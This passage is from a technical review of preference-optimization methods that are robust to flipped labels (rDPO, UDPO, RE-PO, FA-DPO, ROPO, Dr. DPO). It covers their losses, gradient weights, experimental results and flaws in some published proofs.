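The other test used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, with no flips added. The true flip rate was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which did best on held-out pairs from the test set. They measured how much each method improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, relative to the model before preference training. With GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 24.3% for rDPO, 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for cDPO. With Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 as the judge, it was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

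rDPO's lead over DPO is modest here, and it had four chances to find a good setting on test data while DPO had one. cDPO's deficit is the more consistent result, and it matches what the optimum predicts.

Both corrections are easy to use in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for preference training. The *TRL documentation* describes a single smoothing setting, between 0 and 0.5, that serves as the assumed flip rate for either loss. The default is 0, so users have to set a rate themselves to apply a correction.

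### Returning to the exact likelihood

Several newer methods drop both shortcuts and minimize the flip likelihood directly. They differ in where ε comes from.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the model that DPO would learn on flipped labels, solve for the model it should have learned, and substitute one into the other. The result is a loss they call UDPO:

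−log[(e^g + a) / (e^g + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

This is the flip likelihood minus a constant, so it has the same gradient. The user sets a by hand. The loss's maximum gradient weight, (1 − √a)/(1 + √a), shrinks as the assumed flip rate ε rises, from 1 at ε = 0 to 0.33 at 20% and 0.10 at 40%. The paper therefore also tests a version rescaled to restore the maximum to 1, so the user doesn't need to raise the learning rate.

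Wang and colleagues argue that users can safely set ε too high, and prove that the loss still reaches the unbiased optimum if the true flip rate is at or below the assumed one. The proof assumes that annotators who made no mistakes would always agree, so the correct margin is infinite and overestimating ε does no harm. Real preferences are often closer than that. With no flips and an assumed rate of 20%, the loss turns a 70–30 preference into 83–17, and anything above 80–20 into a certainty. The claim therefore holds for the ranking of responses but not for the strength of preferences, which DPO also passes on to the trained model.

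The tests used a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, each with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5 judged each trained model's responses against those of the same model before preference training. Averaged over these six settings, Llama-3.2-3B had a win rate of 85.9% with UDPO and 71.4% with DPO, and Qwen-3-1.7B had 79.4% and 65.9%. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences labeled by an AI model, with no flips added, UDPO led DPO by 74.3% to 65.4% with Llama-3.1-8B and by 60.6% to 56.3% with Qwen-3-8B. rDPO, which has the same optimum as UDPO, came within 1.2 points of UDPO's average on the smaller Llama model and within 4.9 on the smaller Qwen. Those gaps probably reflect how training proceeds on limited data, since the two losses would agree with unlimited data.

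### RE-PO: learning the rate during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the rate while the model trains. They give each annotator a reliability η, the probability that this person's label is correct, which is 1 − ε for that annotator. The method is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden variables, and here the hidden variable is whether each label is correct. For each pair the algorithm computes

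w = ησ(g) / [ησ(g) + (1 − η)σ(−g)],

the probability that the label is correct given the model's current view. It then takes a training step on the loss

−w log σ(g) − (1 − w) log σ(−g)

with w held fixed, and moves η a little toward the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch.

RE-PO looks like a reweighting scheme, but for the DPO loss it is gradient descent on the flip likelihood. The gradient weight of the loss above is wσ(−g) − (1 − w)σ(g), which simplifies to w − σ(g). Substituting the formula for w, with η = 1 − ε, gives

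w − σ(g) = (1 − 2ε)σ(g)σ(−g) / P(g),

the same expression as before. At g = −3 and ε = 0.2, w is 0.166 and σ(g) is 0.047, and the difference is the 0.12 in the table. The match requires a fresh w at every step, which RE-PO's algorithm computes for each batch.

The identity also shows that the DPO update never reverses while η is above one half, because w is then always larger than σ(g). This contradicts Cao and colleagues, who write that the loss turns the update toward the true preference when w approaches zero. A suspicious label loses nearly all of its influence, but the remaining update still favors that label. The update reverses only if the algorithm estimates that the annotator is wrong more often than right.

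RE-PO adds an estimate of η. Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to each annotator's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are already perfect. But at the start of training every margin is 0, so w equals η for every pair and the average w provides no new information. It becomes informative only as training moves the margins away from 0. If the model memorizes a flipped label and reaches g = 3 on that pair, then with η = 0.9 the algorithm assigns a 99% probability to the label being correct. The paper acknowledges a related risk, that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

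Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates on copies of UltraFeedback with increasing amounts of added noise. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on these copies and used GPT-4o's labels as the standard. The estimated reliability stayed close to the actual reliability, both for a single simulated annotator and for two annotators of whom only one became less reliable.

The main results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark in which a language model compares responses with reference answers and the score is adjusted for length. RE-PO raised the win rate of DPO from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B. The training data did not identify the annotators, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one annotator, which reduces it to the flip likelihood with a single learned ε. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified human annotators,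 the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

The starting value of η matters a good deal. The gain of 7.0 points with Mistral came from starting at 0.9, while starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 cut it to between 2.4 and 2.9 points. If the algorithm reliably found the right rate, the starting value should make little difference, so the result still depends partly on the user's guess. The raw win rate, without the length adjustment, varied less, from 31.7% to 33.3%.

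RE-PO also extends to losses that do not come from a probability model, by scoring each order of the two responses with the exponential of its negative loss. For IPO, this gives a related objective rather than a robust version of the original, but it still raised IPO's adjusted win rate by 2.1 points with Mistral and 4.7 with Llama.

### FA-DPO: a separate rate for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* presents flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates ε for each pair and uses that estimate in the flip likelihood. The estimate is based on the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities, and of the model's gains over the reference model. These features don't change if the winner and loser are swapped, so the predicted rate depends on how hard the pair is to judge, not on which response the label favors.

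When ε varies across pairs, a pair with a predicted rate of 0.5 has a gradient weight of zero and drops out of training. Above 0.5, the weight is negative, and training pushes toward the response that the label rejects. Neither effect is possible with a single rate below one half.

The algorithm starts with a warmup phase, in which it fits the flip predictor to the preferences that the language model forms before the model starts to memorize errors. It then trains the language model and the predictor in turns. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model picked the better response in 77% to 85% of clean test pairs without the warmup and in 97% to 99% with it, depending on how often training switched between the two.

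The researchers tested FA-DPO on flips that follow a pattern. They used a randomly initialized logistic model, the same kind as FA-DPO's predictor, to assign each pair a flip probability, and reversed the label wherever that probability exceeded 0.8. They tuned the model to flip a chosen share of the data. These flips hurt plain DPO much more than random flips do, because pairs with similar features are flipped together, so the wrong label becomes the majority among them. They gave FA-DPO's predictor only the length features so that it could not match the flipping model exactly.

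With 40% of the labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO. Its win rate against the model before preference training was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO. Mistral-7B's win rate was 59.0% with FA-DPO and 35.4% with DPO. The gap was widest for the one-billion-parameter Pythia, on a variant of Anthropic's dialogue data where the preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. DPO's accuracy there fell from 98.9% without flips to 58.6% at a 40% flip rate, while FA-DPO's fell only from 99.6% to 98.8%.

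These flips followed a simple rule, and FA-DPO's predictor belongs to the same family of models as that rule. Annotators' real mistakes may be far less predictable from length. The runs without added flips are closer to ordinary use, and FA-DPO's advantage in them is small. On UltraFeedback, Pythia's accuracy rose from 68.2% with DPO to 73.1% with FA-DPO, but its win rates were 67.0% and 66.9%, respectively.

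## ROPO: a loss that eases off disputed pairs, with the worst pairs removed

cDPO, rDPO and the flip likelihood keep every pair in the training data and adjust for the chance that its label is wrong. Robust preference optimization (ROPO), from Liang and colleagues, also throws pairs away. It trains the model with a loss that pushes less on labels the model strongly disputes, drops the pairs with the highest loss, replaces them with new pairs built from the model's own responses, and trains again. The user doesn't have to know the flip rate, but does have to choose what share of the pairs to drop.

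### Why the best weights are zero or one

ROPO gives each pair i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and solves for these weights together with the model's parameters θ. The problem is to minimize

(1/N) Σ w_i · loss_i(θ), subject to Σ w_i = (1 − ρ)N,

where N is the number of pairs and ρ is the share to discard. Without the condition on the sum, setting every weight to zero would solve the problem and teach the model nothing.

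Suppose a pair with a loss of 0.3 has weight 0.6, and a pair with a loss of 2 has weight 0.4. Moving the 0.4 to the low-loss pair keeps the sum of the weights the same and lowers the total loss by 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68. The same move lowers the total whenever a pair has less than full weight and a pair with a higher loss has any weight. The best solution is therefore trimming, which gives weight 1 to the (1 − ρ)N pairs with the lowest loss and weight 0 to the rest.

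ROPO alternates between two steps. It trains the model on the pairs it has kept, then ranks all pairs by their loss under the new model and keeps the share with the lowest loss. Neither step should raise the objective, which cannot go below zero, so its value converges. This guarantee is weak, because the process can settle on a poor solution and the dropped pairs may not be the flipped ones.

In the 1,000-pair example, once the model has a margin of 3 in favor of the better response, a clean pair has a DPO loss of 0.05 and a flipped pair 3.05. Dropping the fifth of pairs with the highest loss then removes exactly the 200 flips. Trimming has to happen partway through training, because every pair has the same loss at the start, and the model may have memorized the flips by late in training.

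### How well the loss ranks pairs

Liang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.3 that the DPO loss ranks clean and flipped pairs unreliably before training has converged. Take one pair of each kind, both with a true preference probability P. The clean label is certain to have the lower loss only if the model's probabilities are within

(1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

of those that fit the flipped dataset exactly. With 30% flips and a true preference of 60–40, an exact fit gives the two labels probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46, so an error of 0.04 on each is enough to erase the difference. With 20% flips and a 90–10 preference, the model can be off by up to 0.24.

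The sigmoid loss, σ(−g), does better by this measure. Because the loss is symmetric, its best fit gives the favored response a probability of 1 at any flip rate below one half. The clean label then has a loss of 0 and the flipped label a loss of 1, so the ranking stays correct with errors of up to 0.5.

This comparison overstates the sigmoid loss's advantage. An untrained model gives every label a probability of 0.5, which is 0.04 away from DPO's optimum in the 60–40 example and 0.5 away from the sigmoid's. In both cases the model starts exactly at the limit, so both theorems require roughly that training has moved the pair in the right direction. The DPO, sigmoid and ROPO losses also all fall steadily as g rises, so for any given model they rank the pairs identically, and trimming by any of them would drop the same pairs.

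The choice of loss matters because a loss that drives the margins of clean and flipped pairs further apart in training leaves more room for error on individual pairs. When Llama-2-7B was trained with ROPO on the Reddit summarization dataset, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth were flips, compared with the 34% reported earlier for DPO. At those rates, dropping the 200 highest-loss pairs from the 1,000-pair example would lower the share of flips from 20% to 10% with ROPO and to 16.5% with DPO.

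### From DPO's gradient weight to the ROPO loss

ROPO multiplies DPO's gradient weight, σ(−g), by a factor that shrinks as the model disputes a label more strongly:

[4α/(1 + α)²] · σ(−g) · [1 + ασ(g)], with α ≥ 1.

The last bracket is close to 1 + α when the model's ranking of the pair matches the label and close to 1 when its ranking is strongly reversed. The constant in front makes the largest possible weight 1.

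Multiplying out the two factors that depend on g gives σ(−g) + ασ(g)σ(−g). The first term is the gradient weight of the DPO loss, and σ(g)σ(−g) is the gradient weight of the sigmoid loss. The loss that produces this gradient is therefore

[4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(g) + ασ(−g)],

or DPO plus a sigmoid term that counts α times as much. Liang and colleagues use α = 14.

Let s = σ(−g). The gradient weight is proportional to (1 + α)s − αs², a parabola that peaks at s = (1 + α)/(2α). For α = 14, the peak is at s ≈ 0.54, or g ≈ −0.14, where the model has just begun to disagree with the label. As g decreases further, s approaches 1 and the weight falls toward 4α/(1 + α)² = 56/225 ≈ 0.25. The weight therefore doesn't fall to zero, and the loss is unbounded because its DPO term keeps growing.

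The table gives gradient weights for the three values of α that Liang and colleagues tried. The last two columns apply them to the 1,000 pairs with 200 flips.

| Loss | g = 3 | g = 0 | g = −3 | g = −10 | Flips' share of weight at a margin of 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 83% | 0.80 |
| ROPO, α = 6 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 49% | 0.95 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 37% | 0.98 |
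| ROPO, α = 30 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 29% | 0.99 |

With α = 14 and a margin of 3, the 800 clean pairs push the margin up with a total weight of 135, and the 200 flipped pairs push it down with 79, which is 37% of the combined weight. The margin keeps rising until the fitted probability reaches 0.98. At a margin of 3, ROPO gives the flipped pairs less weight than DPO would and the clean pairs more than three times as much.

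The drawback is that ROPO exaggerates moderate preferences. If annotators split 60–40 and no labels are flipped, the loss with α = 14 is minimized at a probability of 0.88. With 30% flips the minimum is at 0.75, compared with 0.54 for DPO, so neither loss recovers 0.6. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because its softer probabilities might stop a model from discriminating against minorities, but at this setting the term softens the probabilities very little.

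### Replacing the discarded pairs

Dropping a pair also drops its prompt. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which would be lost from training because someone mislabeled its responses. To keep such prompts, ROPO samples three new responses from the model for each discarded pair and matches each one with each of the two original responses. In all six candidate pairs, ROPO treats the original response as the winner and the new one as the loser. It then adds the candidate with the lowest loss to the training data.

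The procedure needs no outside judge, but its labels are reliable only if the dataset's responses are better than the model's. That is plausible when a stronger model wrote them, but less so as the model being trained improves. The procedure can also label a response that annotators rejected as the winner. The candidate with the lowest loss is the one whose new label best matches the model's existing preference, so it usually has a small gradient weight.

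### Results with 20% and 40% flips

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, with the original labels and with 20% or 40% of them flipped. UltraFeedback, with 64,000 prompts, and Alpaca Comparison, with 52,000, are dialogue datasets in which GPT-4 scored responses from several language models. The third, TL;DR, has human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. To evaluate the trained models, GPT-4 compared their answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and their summaries of 500 test posts with the dataset's preferred summaries. A tie counted as half a win.

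| Win rate (%) | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, 0% | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| Mistral, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Llama, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
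| Llama, TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

ROPO had the highest win rate in all 18 settings, ahead of DPO, IPO, rDPO and cDPO. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered its win rate by at most 3.4 points, while DPO's fell by up to 21.6. ROPO also kept improving with longer training. On TL;DR with 20% of the labels flipped, Llama's win rate with ROPO rose from 58.4% after one epoch to 78.0% after three, while its win rate with DPO fell from 42.4% to 39.2%.

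The tuning did not favor ROPO at the higher flip rates. Liang and colleagues chose α and ρ on data without added flips and left them unchanged, but searched for the best assumed flip rate for rDPO and cDPO at every level of flips. The cDPO scores may not be a fair measure of that method, though, because the formula printed in the paper puts the larger weight on the rejected response, the reverse of the usual definition. If the experiments used that formula, they trained cDPO toward the wrong answers. In the version published in 2025, Liang and colleagues add more model architectures and four other patterns of noise, and report that ROPO's lead over the baselines still grows with the noise rate.

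### What the loss, the trimming and the resampling contribute

Liang and colleagues also added ROPO's parts one at a time, using Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

| Win rate (%) | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| ROPO loss and trimming | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| ROPO loss, trimming and resampling | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

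At 40% flips, changing the loss adds 3.7 points, trimming adds 1.7 and resampling subtracts 0.4. The loss contributes more than trimming at both 20% and 40% flips, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of ROPO. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 87%, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the gain from trimming could be chance, but the 3.7-point gain from the loss is less likely to be. The experiment doesn't include trimming with the ordinary DPO loss, so it can't show whether trimming would work without the new loss.

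Trimming can also backfire, because the model selects its own training data. A model that has learned a wrong pattern will drop the correct labels that contradict it and then become more confident in the mistake. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reward models with 3 billion parameters. With 20% of the labels flipped, a ROPO-style reward model picked the better response more often than an ordinary one, 69.7% against 67.8% on average. With 40% flipped, it did worse, 57.7% against 62.8%. The failure was largest on data unlike the training set. After training on Anthropic's dialogues with 40% of the labels flipped, the ROPO-style model scored 51.3% on the RewardBench test, hardly better than guessing, while the ordinary model scored 64.4%.

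Zhang and colleagues propose training two models side by side, with each choosing the low-loss pairs that the other learns from. The models make somewhat different mistakes, so neither trains only on its own. With 40% of pairs flipped, this raised average accuracy to 68.2%. When they applied the same idea to DPO, the resulting model beat ROPO on 53% of the prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark and lost on 15%. The method takes more compute because it requires training a second model.

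### How much of the gain without flips is about noise

Without any added label flips, ROPO beat DPO on TL;DR by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama. Liang and colleagues take gains like these as a sign that the original datasets already contain many wrong labels. That may be partly true, but their ablation shows that resampling also contributes. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, the new loss and trimming left Mistral slightly below DPO, and only resampling lifted it above. The DPO score in that comparison, 90.6%, is Zephyr-Beta's published result rather than a new run, so the half-point difference between DPO and full ROPO means little.

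Unlike DPO, resampling trains the model on its own responses, marked as worse than the dataset's. This resembles the TL;DR test, in which GPT-4 compares the model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. There is no ablation on TL;DR, so the 16 points could come from resampling, from the loss or from removing real errors.

Cho and colleagues independently tested ROPO against DPO models trained on the same data, so a 50% win rate is a tie. On unflipped UltraFeedback, ROPO's win rate averaged 59.6% over three base models and seven test sets. The advantage persisted across three random seeds, and also when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the reward model used as the main judge. But ROPO averaged only 39.0% on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues with better preferred responses, and 34.6% on Nectar. Its lowest win rate in any single test was 12.7%.

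ROPO beat DPO on UltraFeedback, where an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, but lost by two to one on the cleaner datasets. This pattern supports the explanation that Liang and colleagues give. However, a method that only removed errors should roughly tie with DPO on clean data, so some part of ROPO does harm there, though the results don't show which. ROPO helps more clearly against flipped labels. With Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar, its win rate over DPO was 25.9% without added flips, 56.5% with 20% and 69.3% with 30%.

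High-loss pairs are also not always errors. Zhang and colleagues sorted Anthropic's original pairs by their loss during training and by how much that loss fluctuated. The pairs with fluctuating losses included some that people also found hard to judge. A reward model trained only on a low-loss half of the data produced a better language model than one trained on all of it. GPT-4 preferred the first language model's answers to the reference responses on 40.7% of helpfulness prompts, compared with 32.0% for the second. Some of the gain from trimming on unflipped data may therefore come from leaving out pairs that are hard to judge.

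### Choosing the share to drop

Liang and colleagues tried dropping 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs on UltraFeedback. Dropping 20% or 30% generally worked better than dropping 10%. They recommend 20% because they estimate the noise in real preference data at 20% to 30%, but they acknowledge that a share fixed in advance can remove too many or too few pairs. In RE-PO, Cao and colleagues avoid choosing a share by estimating each label's reliability during training, although their results depended on the starting estimate.

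A better way to set the share is to measure the flip rate first. Zhang and colleagues suggest having people or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. For a dataset of 60,000 pairs this means 3,000 new labels, enough to measure the rate of disagreement to within about 1.5 points. The disagreement rate overstates the flip rate, though, because the new labels also contain mistakes. If 20% of the original labels and 10% of the new ones are wrong, independently of each other, the two sets will disagree on

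0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

of pairs. Real differences of opinion add to this. Two careful annotators will disagree 42% of the time on a pair that splits people 70–30.

It is therefore safer to drop a somewhat smaller share of pairs than the measured disagreement rate. The ROPO loss can tolerate some of the remaining flipped labels, as it did when Liang and colleagues dropped 20% of the pairs from data with 40% flips. Zhang and colleagues likewise dropped only 30% at that flip rate. Dropping too many pairs removes correctly labeled ones, specifically those the model has found hardest to learn. If the relabeled sample shows few errors, Cho and colleagues' results on HH-Golden and Nectar are a reason to stay with plain DPO.

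## Dr. DPO and wDPO: reweighting and capping high-loss pairs

ROPO's trimming gives each pair a weight of zero or one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed a smoother rule called Dr. DPO (for "distributionally robustifying DPO"), under which a pair counts for less the higher its loss. The objective is

−β′ log E[σ(g)^(1/β′)],

where E is the average over the dataset and β′ is a new parameter, separate from DPO's β. The user doesn't need to know the flip rate or choose a share of pairs to drop, and the change to DPO's code is one line.

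### Bad responses and bad labels

Wu and colleagues divide noise into two kinds. Pointwise noise is a poor response, such as a film review full of meaningless chatter. Pairwise noise is a flipped label. They argue that plain DPO already copes with pointwise noise, because its objective amounts to searching for the best model within a KL divergence η of the reference model. To a good approximation, β and η are related by

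β = √(V/2η),

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference model. A poor reference model calls for a wider search and so a smaller β. Halving β allows four times the divergence.

They tested this by adding poor data to the supervised training that produces the reference model. With GPT-2 Large on film reviews, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1 when all of that data was poor. On Anthropic's dialogues, the best β fell as they put more rejected responses into the supervised training. These results support a smaller β when the reference model is poor. The experiments don't test poor responses inside the preference pairs, which stayed the same in both. Fujisawa and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as proof that DPO is robust to noisy responses.

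When Wu and colleagues trained DPO with 40% of the film-review pairs flipped, no β they tried, including smaller values, matched training on clean labels. They developed Dr. DPO to address this problem.

### A best case under a worst-case name

Distributionally robust optimization usually prepares a model for the worst case. Among all reweightings of the data that stay close to the original, it finds the one with the highest loss and trains on that. With a KL penalty of strength β′ on the reweighting, the objective is

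β′ log E[exp(loss/β′)],

which favors the pairs with the highest loss. This makes sense when rare, difficult and correct examples matter. With flipped labels it is the wrong approach: at β′ = 1, a pair's gradient weight is proportional to e^(−g), which is 20 at g = −3 and about 22,000 at g = −10.

Dr. DPO searches in the other direction. Wu and colleagues maximize the log-likelihood over reweightings, and the log-likelihood is minus the loss, so they pick the reweighting under which the model looks best:

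min over Q of {average loss under Q + β′ KL(Q ‖ data)} = −β′ log E[exp(−loss/β′)].

For DPO, exp(−loss) equals σ(g), and substituting this gives the Dr. DPO objective. The best Q weights each pair in proportion to σ(g)^(1/β′), so low-loss pairs gain weight. As β′ grows, the weights even out and the objective approaches plain DPO, while a β′ near zero puts nearly all the weight on the pairs with the lowest loss.

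The paper's own example shows the direction. Two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, the second because of a flipped label. At β′ = 0.1 their weights are about 2 and 0. Wu and colleagues call this a worst-case distribution, though it is the best case for the model. The usual meaning of the term applies in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which prepares a model for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. (One of its methods is called WDPO, after the Wasserstein distance, and has nothing to do with the wDPO described below.)

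The confusion also affects the paper's main guarantee. Theorem 4.2 is supposed to show that the loss on a correctly labeled dataset is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes with more data. But the proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below. The loss under the most favorable reweighting can't exceed the loss under any other reweighting in the same range, so a low Dr. DPO loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on clean data. The method therefore has to be justified by its gradient instead.

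### The weight of a pair

Differentiating the objective with respect to one pair's margin gives the gradient weight

σ(g)^(1/β′) · σ(−g) / E[σ(g)^(1/β′)].

The factor σ(−g) is DPO's weight, and σ(g)^(1/β′) shrinks as the model favors the rejected response more strongly. The average in the denominator is the same for every pair. The table applies this weighting to the 1,000 pairs with 200 flipped labels, at a margin of 3 in favor of the better response.

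| β′ | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flips' share of total weight | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.003 | 1% | no finite optimum |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 20% | no finite optimum |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.252 | 53% | 0.94 |
| DPO (β′ → ∞) | 0.047 | 0.953 | 83% | 0.80 |

At β′ = 1, a clean pair and the same pair with its label flipped have equal weight at every margin, because σ(g)σ(−g) is the same for g and −g. The flipped pairs' share of the total weight then equals their share of the dataset, so the clean majority always determines the direction of the update. Below 1, the flipped pairs' share of the weight is smaller than their share of the dataset.

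A small β′ can also reinforce wrong preferences. At β′ = 0.5, if a group of similar pairs has a shared margin below −1.39, the gradient lowers that margin further even though 80% of the labels are right. Training starts at a margin of zero, so this can happen only if updates from other pairs first push the group's margin below −1.39.

None of these settings recovers the strength of a preference. Even with no flips, β′ = 2 turns a 60–40 preference into 69–31, and β′ = 1 turns it into a certainty.

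### At β′ = 1, the sigmoid loss

Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 by default, which makes the objective −log E[σ(g)]. Nishimori and colleagues study the plain sigmoid loss, whose average is S = E[σ(−g)]. Since σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, Dr. DPO's objective here equals −log(1 − S), which increases with S, so the two losses have the same minimizer on the full dataset.

The gradients of Dr. DPO and the sigmoid loss also point in the same direction. Dr. DPO's gradient is the sigmoid loss's gradient multiplied by 1/(1 − S), which is 2 at the start of training and falls toward 1 as the model fits the labels. Common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel slow changes in gradient scale like this one.

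For other values of β′, when the average covers all the data, Dr. DPO has the same minimizer as the ordinary per-pair loss β′[1 − σ(g)^(1/β′)], which never exceeds β′. The logarithm and shared average in Dr. DPO therefore don't change the minimizer in this case.

### Whether Dr. DPO redescends

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier version of DPO, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. In Appendix G.4 of their paper, they derive Dr. DPO's influence function and conclude that, like DPO's, it tends to a nonzero constant as a flipped label becomes less plausible, but the derivation contains a mistake.

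The proof starts from the correct gradient, in which the denominator averages σ(g)^(1/β′) over the whole contaminated dataset. In the stated influence function, the denominator averages over only the flipped pairs. The flipped pairs' values of σ(g)^(1/β′) are then divided by their own average, so the results always average 1, however small the original values become. With a single flipped pair, the factor cancels completely, leaving plain DPO's weight.

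The step can be redone with the original denominator. Let v be the direction in parameter space that raises the labeled winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. At the best fit, the gradient is zero:

{(1 − ε) · A_clean + ε · A_flip} / D = 0,

where A is the average of σ(g)^(1/β′) · σ(−g) · v over the clean or the flipped pairs, and D is the average of σ(g)^(1/β′) over all of them. D is a single positive number, so it cannot affect where the expression is zero, and it drops out. Differentiating the rest with respect to ε at ε = 0, where A_clean is zero, gives

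influence = H⁻¹ · A_flip.

H measures how A_clean changes with the parameters and doesn't depend on the flipped pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that v is bounded. As g falls, σ(g)^(1/β′) goes to zero and σ(−g) goes to 1, so A_flip goes to zero. With β′ = 1 and clean pairs at a margin of 3, a flipped pair at g = −10 has a weight of about 0.00005, whereas the published formula gives it a weight of 1.

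Dr. DPO is therefore redescending for every finite β′ by Fujisawa and colleagues' own definition, so Hölder-DPO was not the first version of DPO with that property. Hölder-DPO's influence vanishes because of the factor σ(g)^γ, which has the same form as Dr. DPO's factor, σ(g)^(1/β′), with γ = 1/β′. Dr. DPO's factor can shrink slowly, though. At β′ = 10, it is still 0.37 for a pair at g = −10.

### What changes in a small batch

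In practice the average runs over a batch, the pairs that the model processes together. In a batch of one, σ(g)^(1/β′) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so Dr. DPO is exactly DPO. In a larger batch, a flipped pair loses its weight only if another pair in the batch has a higher fitted probability. If every pair in the batch is flipped, their weights are as large as under DPO. The published influence function describes this last case.

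Suppose β′ = 1 and the flipped pairs all have very negative margins. A flipped pair has a weight near 1 when the other B − 1 pairs in its batch are also flipped, which happens with probability ε^(B−1). For batches of four, this probability is 0.8% at a flip rate of 20% and 6.4% at 40%. Flipped pairs also gain weight in batches with two or three flips. With margins of 3, batches of four and a flip rate of 20%, the flipped pairs' average share of the total weight is 28%, compared with 20% for the full-data average.

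At a flip rate of 40%, the share is 59% and the margin falls, whereas the full-data objective would keep raising it. With batches of 32, the share drops to 41%, so the problem occurs mostly with very small batches.

Small batches are common when memory is short. Fujisawa and colleagues used batches of four in their dialogue tests and accumulated gradients over eight batches before each update. Accumulating gradients doesn't increase the number of pairs averaged inside the logarithm, because the loss is computed separately for each batch. Dr. DPO, one of their baselines, would have averaged over four pairs, which probably put it at a disadvantage at high flip rates. A user with little memory can avoid this by training on the per-pair loss β′[1 − σ(g)^(1/β′)], which needs no average.

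### Dr. DPO's first tests

In 2024 Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with up to 40% of the labels flipped. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the trained model's implied reward is higher for the preferred response. For the win rate, they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| | Accuracy, 0% flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
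|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO led throughout, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as DPO's 8.4. Most of its lead with 40% of labels flipped was already present with none flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute that initial lead to errors already in the dataset, which is plausible for Anthropic's dialogues.

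The win rates are a less convincing measure of robustness. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. A loss that ignored every flipped label would at best keep the same win rate, so the rise must come from noise in the evaluation or from some other effect of the flips on training. At 40% flips, the KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO, so the rise did not come from moving further from the reference model.

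With Llama-2-13B, the win rates were 63.7% for Dr. DPO, 60.5% for rDPO, 59.1% for DPO and 53.5% for cDPO. The best β′ for accuracy fell as the flip rate rose, which is consistent with the weights in the earlier table.

Dr. DPO has since become a standard baseline. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared it with a newer method, DPO-PRO, on UltraFeedback with simulated preference flips. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO generally trailed at low noise but beat both DPO and Dr. DPO at high noise.

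### wDPO: correcting a few labels and capping the rest

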